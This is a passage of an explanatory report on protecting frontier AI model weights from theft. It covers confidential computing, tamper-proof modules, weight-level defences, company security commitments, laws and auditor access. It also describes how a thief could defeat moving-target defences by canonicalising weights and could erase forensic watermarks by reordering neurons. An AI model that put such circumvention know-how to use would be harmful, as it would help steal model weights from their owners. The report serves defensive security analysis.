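Owners encrypt stored weights even at SL1, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Someone who controls the server then can read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that the server's operating system can't read. The hardware can also prove cryptographically which program it is running.

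RAND says that for confidential computing to protect weights, the decryption key must never leave the protected area, which must also withstand physical attack. The area should run only audited, signed code that returns nothing except the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among measures for the whole field.

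Current chips don't yet meet these conditions. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, so the AI chip can't enforce them on its own. Vendors also don't guarantee that commercial products will resist physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to combine operations that are harmless separately. For example, one approved operation might copy data into a buffer and another might send out whatever the buffer contains.

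Confidential computing is most useful against remote intruders and dishonest server administrators. It can fail against someone who tampers with the chip in the factory or the data centre, or who gets malicious code approved and signed.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

RAND's most ambitious proposal is a device that holds the weights permanently and offers only inference and a restricted form of fine-tuning. Organisations already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to hold the private keys for secure websites. A tamper-proof case would protect the weights, and the hardware would restrict fine-tuning so that nobody could use it to extract them.

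Unlike a private key, which is tiny, a large model fills terabytes and runs across many chips that constantly exchange data. In 2024 RAND knew of no working tamper-proof module for model weights and listed many unsolved design questions, including how to keep the chips synchronised during training. *AI Security Priorities* ranked such a module eighth in importance.

Even a perfect module would protect the weights only if nobody could compute them from its permitted outputs. It would not stop distillation, which needs only the model's outputs. Its main remaining weakness would be the supply chain, because a manufacturer working for an attacker could build in a hidden way to extract the weights.

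### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three cheaper defences that change the model's weights. They first tried to make a model harder to compress. A compressor exploits similarities between the rows of a weight matrix, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with an extra penalty,

Σ C_ij² over all i ≠ j,

where C_ij measures how rows i and j vary together. This made compression only 3–10% more costly. If the compressed file grew by the same amount, the 187.5-day theft would take 193–206 days and its chance of success would fall from 83% to 81–82%.

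They also examined a moving-target defence, which regularly replaces the weights with an equivalent set so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. As a simplified example, suppose an attention layer depends only on the product of a query weight and a key weight. The weights are 6 and 2 on Monday and 3 and 4 on Tuesday, so the product is 12 on both days. A thief who takes the 6 on Monday and the 4 on Tuesday gets a product of 24.

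The thief can get around this by converting the weights to a standard form (canonicalising them) before taking anything. For instance, both days' pairs could become 1 and 12. With real query and key matrices, the product A·Bᵀ is the same on both days, so the thief can apply singular value decomposition to it and get the same directions.

Some ambiguity remains even then, and the thief needs training to resolve it. Brown and colleagues put one canonicalised layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B into a smaller Qwen model and trained only the rotations that connected it. The layer worked again after tens of training steps. Relearning all the layers of the full model at once was much harder, and the researchers didn't carry out a complete layer-by-layer attack. The defence could therefore delay a thief, but nobody has shown that it would stop one.

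The third method, a forensic watermark, doesn't prevent theft but can help the owner trace it. The owner picks R weights in one layer and gives each a secret sign Sⱼ, either +1 or −1. To store a bit b, also +1 or −1, the owner changes each chosen weight wⱼ to wⱼ + γbSⱼ. To read the bit from a suspect file, the owner computes

r = (1/γR)·Σ wⱼSⱼ,

using the weights in that file. The mark contributes exactly b to r, while the original weights contribute random noise. Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The noise then has a standard deviation of only about 1/6, so the sign of r almost always reveals the bit. They overlaid many bits, with extra ones to correct errors, to record when and where the owner had made each copy. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second.

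The message hidden in the weights remained readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, because the researchers' hypothetical thief compresses the model heavily and then retrains it on about a billion tokens. The researchers also didn't test deliberate removal. A thief could reorder the layer's neurons without changing the model's answers, which would move the marked weights to other positions. The owner could probably undo this by matching the neurons to those in the original, but a thief who combined reordering with other changes might still erase the message.

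A weight watermark can't identify a distilled student. The decoder needs the suspect's weights, and a student's weights have no connection to the secret signs, so r is close to zero for every bit and the decoded message is random. Even a student built on the teacher's own base would probably not inherit the mark, because subliminal learning passes on changes that affect the teacher's outputs, and Brown and colleagues designed the watermark to affect the model's error as little as possible. To detect distillation, the owner would need evidence from the student's outputs or from account records.

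### Company commitments and legal duties

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced stronger controls on weights along with Claude Opus 4, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve them. For systems that could automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but Anthropic won't commit to that level unless its competitors do the same. Anthropic argues that if one company slowed down to add protections, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

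Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of completing most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The policy describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, so the company could need SL4 before it meets even this lower target.

In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a small prototype, which largely left out physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow its staff. It also planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

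The law gives companies a lot of freedom in how they protect weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. It doesn't set a required level of security, and it treats a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents instead of California's 15 days.

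The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They must report a serious security breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one.

### Auditors without a copy

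Strict weight security can hinder auditors who need access to a model's internals. RAND's benchmarks bar third-party services from the weights at SL3 and all third parties at SL4. RAND also notes that many existing interpretability tools give their users full access to the weights, which SL3 allows only on an isolated network.

Thiergart and colleagues propose instead that auditors run their interpretability work inside the model's enclave and take away only the results. Auditors couldn't take much raw data under a strict cap anyway. In a model with 80 layers and hidden vectors of 8,192 entries, the 16-bit activations for a single token fill 1.3 megabytes. One gigabyte, the monthly allowance that RAND suggests for a researcher, would hold the activations for about 760 tokens, or just over a page of text. A result such as a trained linear probe for one layer would take up only 16 kilobytes.

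This arrangement gives the owner a lot of control over the audit. All code must be tested and signed before it runs in the enclave, which slows the auditors down and may reveal what they are looking for. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a prototype that Anthropic built to detect tampering, which checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Auditors could use a similar check to confirm that they are testing the right model, if they could run it themselves.

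Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. Independence is difficult because the company could end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding.

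### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Critics of expensive weight security can point out that a stolen model soon loses value because of open models and distillation, as the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one. RAND agrees that guarding copies of a model is pointless once the public can download it.

If other models will soon catch up, protecting the weights is less valuable but also easier, because the owner only needs to delay the theft until then. Limits on outgoing data can therefore be worthwhile even if they can't prevent a theft indefinitely. The compressed text-only theft takes about six months, twice the three months other models need to catch up, so by the time the thief finished, anyone could download a model about as good. If the server also sends images, however, the same theft takes 3.7 days and the thief keeps nearly all of the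 lead.

The argument is weaker for unreleased models, because the gap is measured from a model's public release. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, someone who steals it on the first day has about nine months before open models catch up. Thiergart and colleagues expect such models to become more valuable as companies use them to automate AI research. An adversary could use a stolen model in the same way, and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Abilities that the owner has suppressed may also stay valuable for longer, since a model distilled from its outputs won't necessarily learn them.

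Companies have to start protecting a model before they know how valuable it will be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

Protecting the weights won't preserve a company's lead if its research methods leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these methods, and someone can pass on some methods in a brief conversation. A state with enough chips could use stolen methods to train its own model. A criminal group couldn't afford the training, so it would benefit more from stolen weights. Even against criminals, how much one company's security spending benefits society depends on its competitors, because thieves can steal a similar model from whichever company protects it least.

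Some people who recommend more spending also stand to gain from it. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and that two of them own shares in the company. Their recommendations may still be right, but they include no estimate of how much theft the spending would prevent.

How much security is worth paying for depends on the model. Restricting access, moving image generation to other servers and adding watermarks cost little compared with training a leading model, so they make sense for almost any closed model. The isolated buildings and special hardware of SL5 are much harder to justify for a product that open models will match within months. They make more sense for a model that a company uses to automate its own research, or one with dangerous abilities that no public model has.
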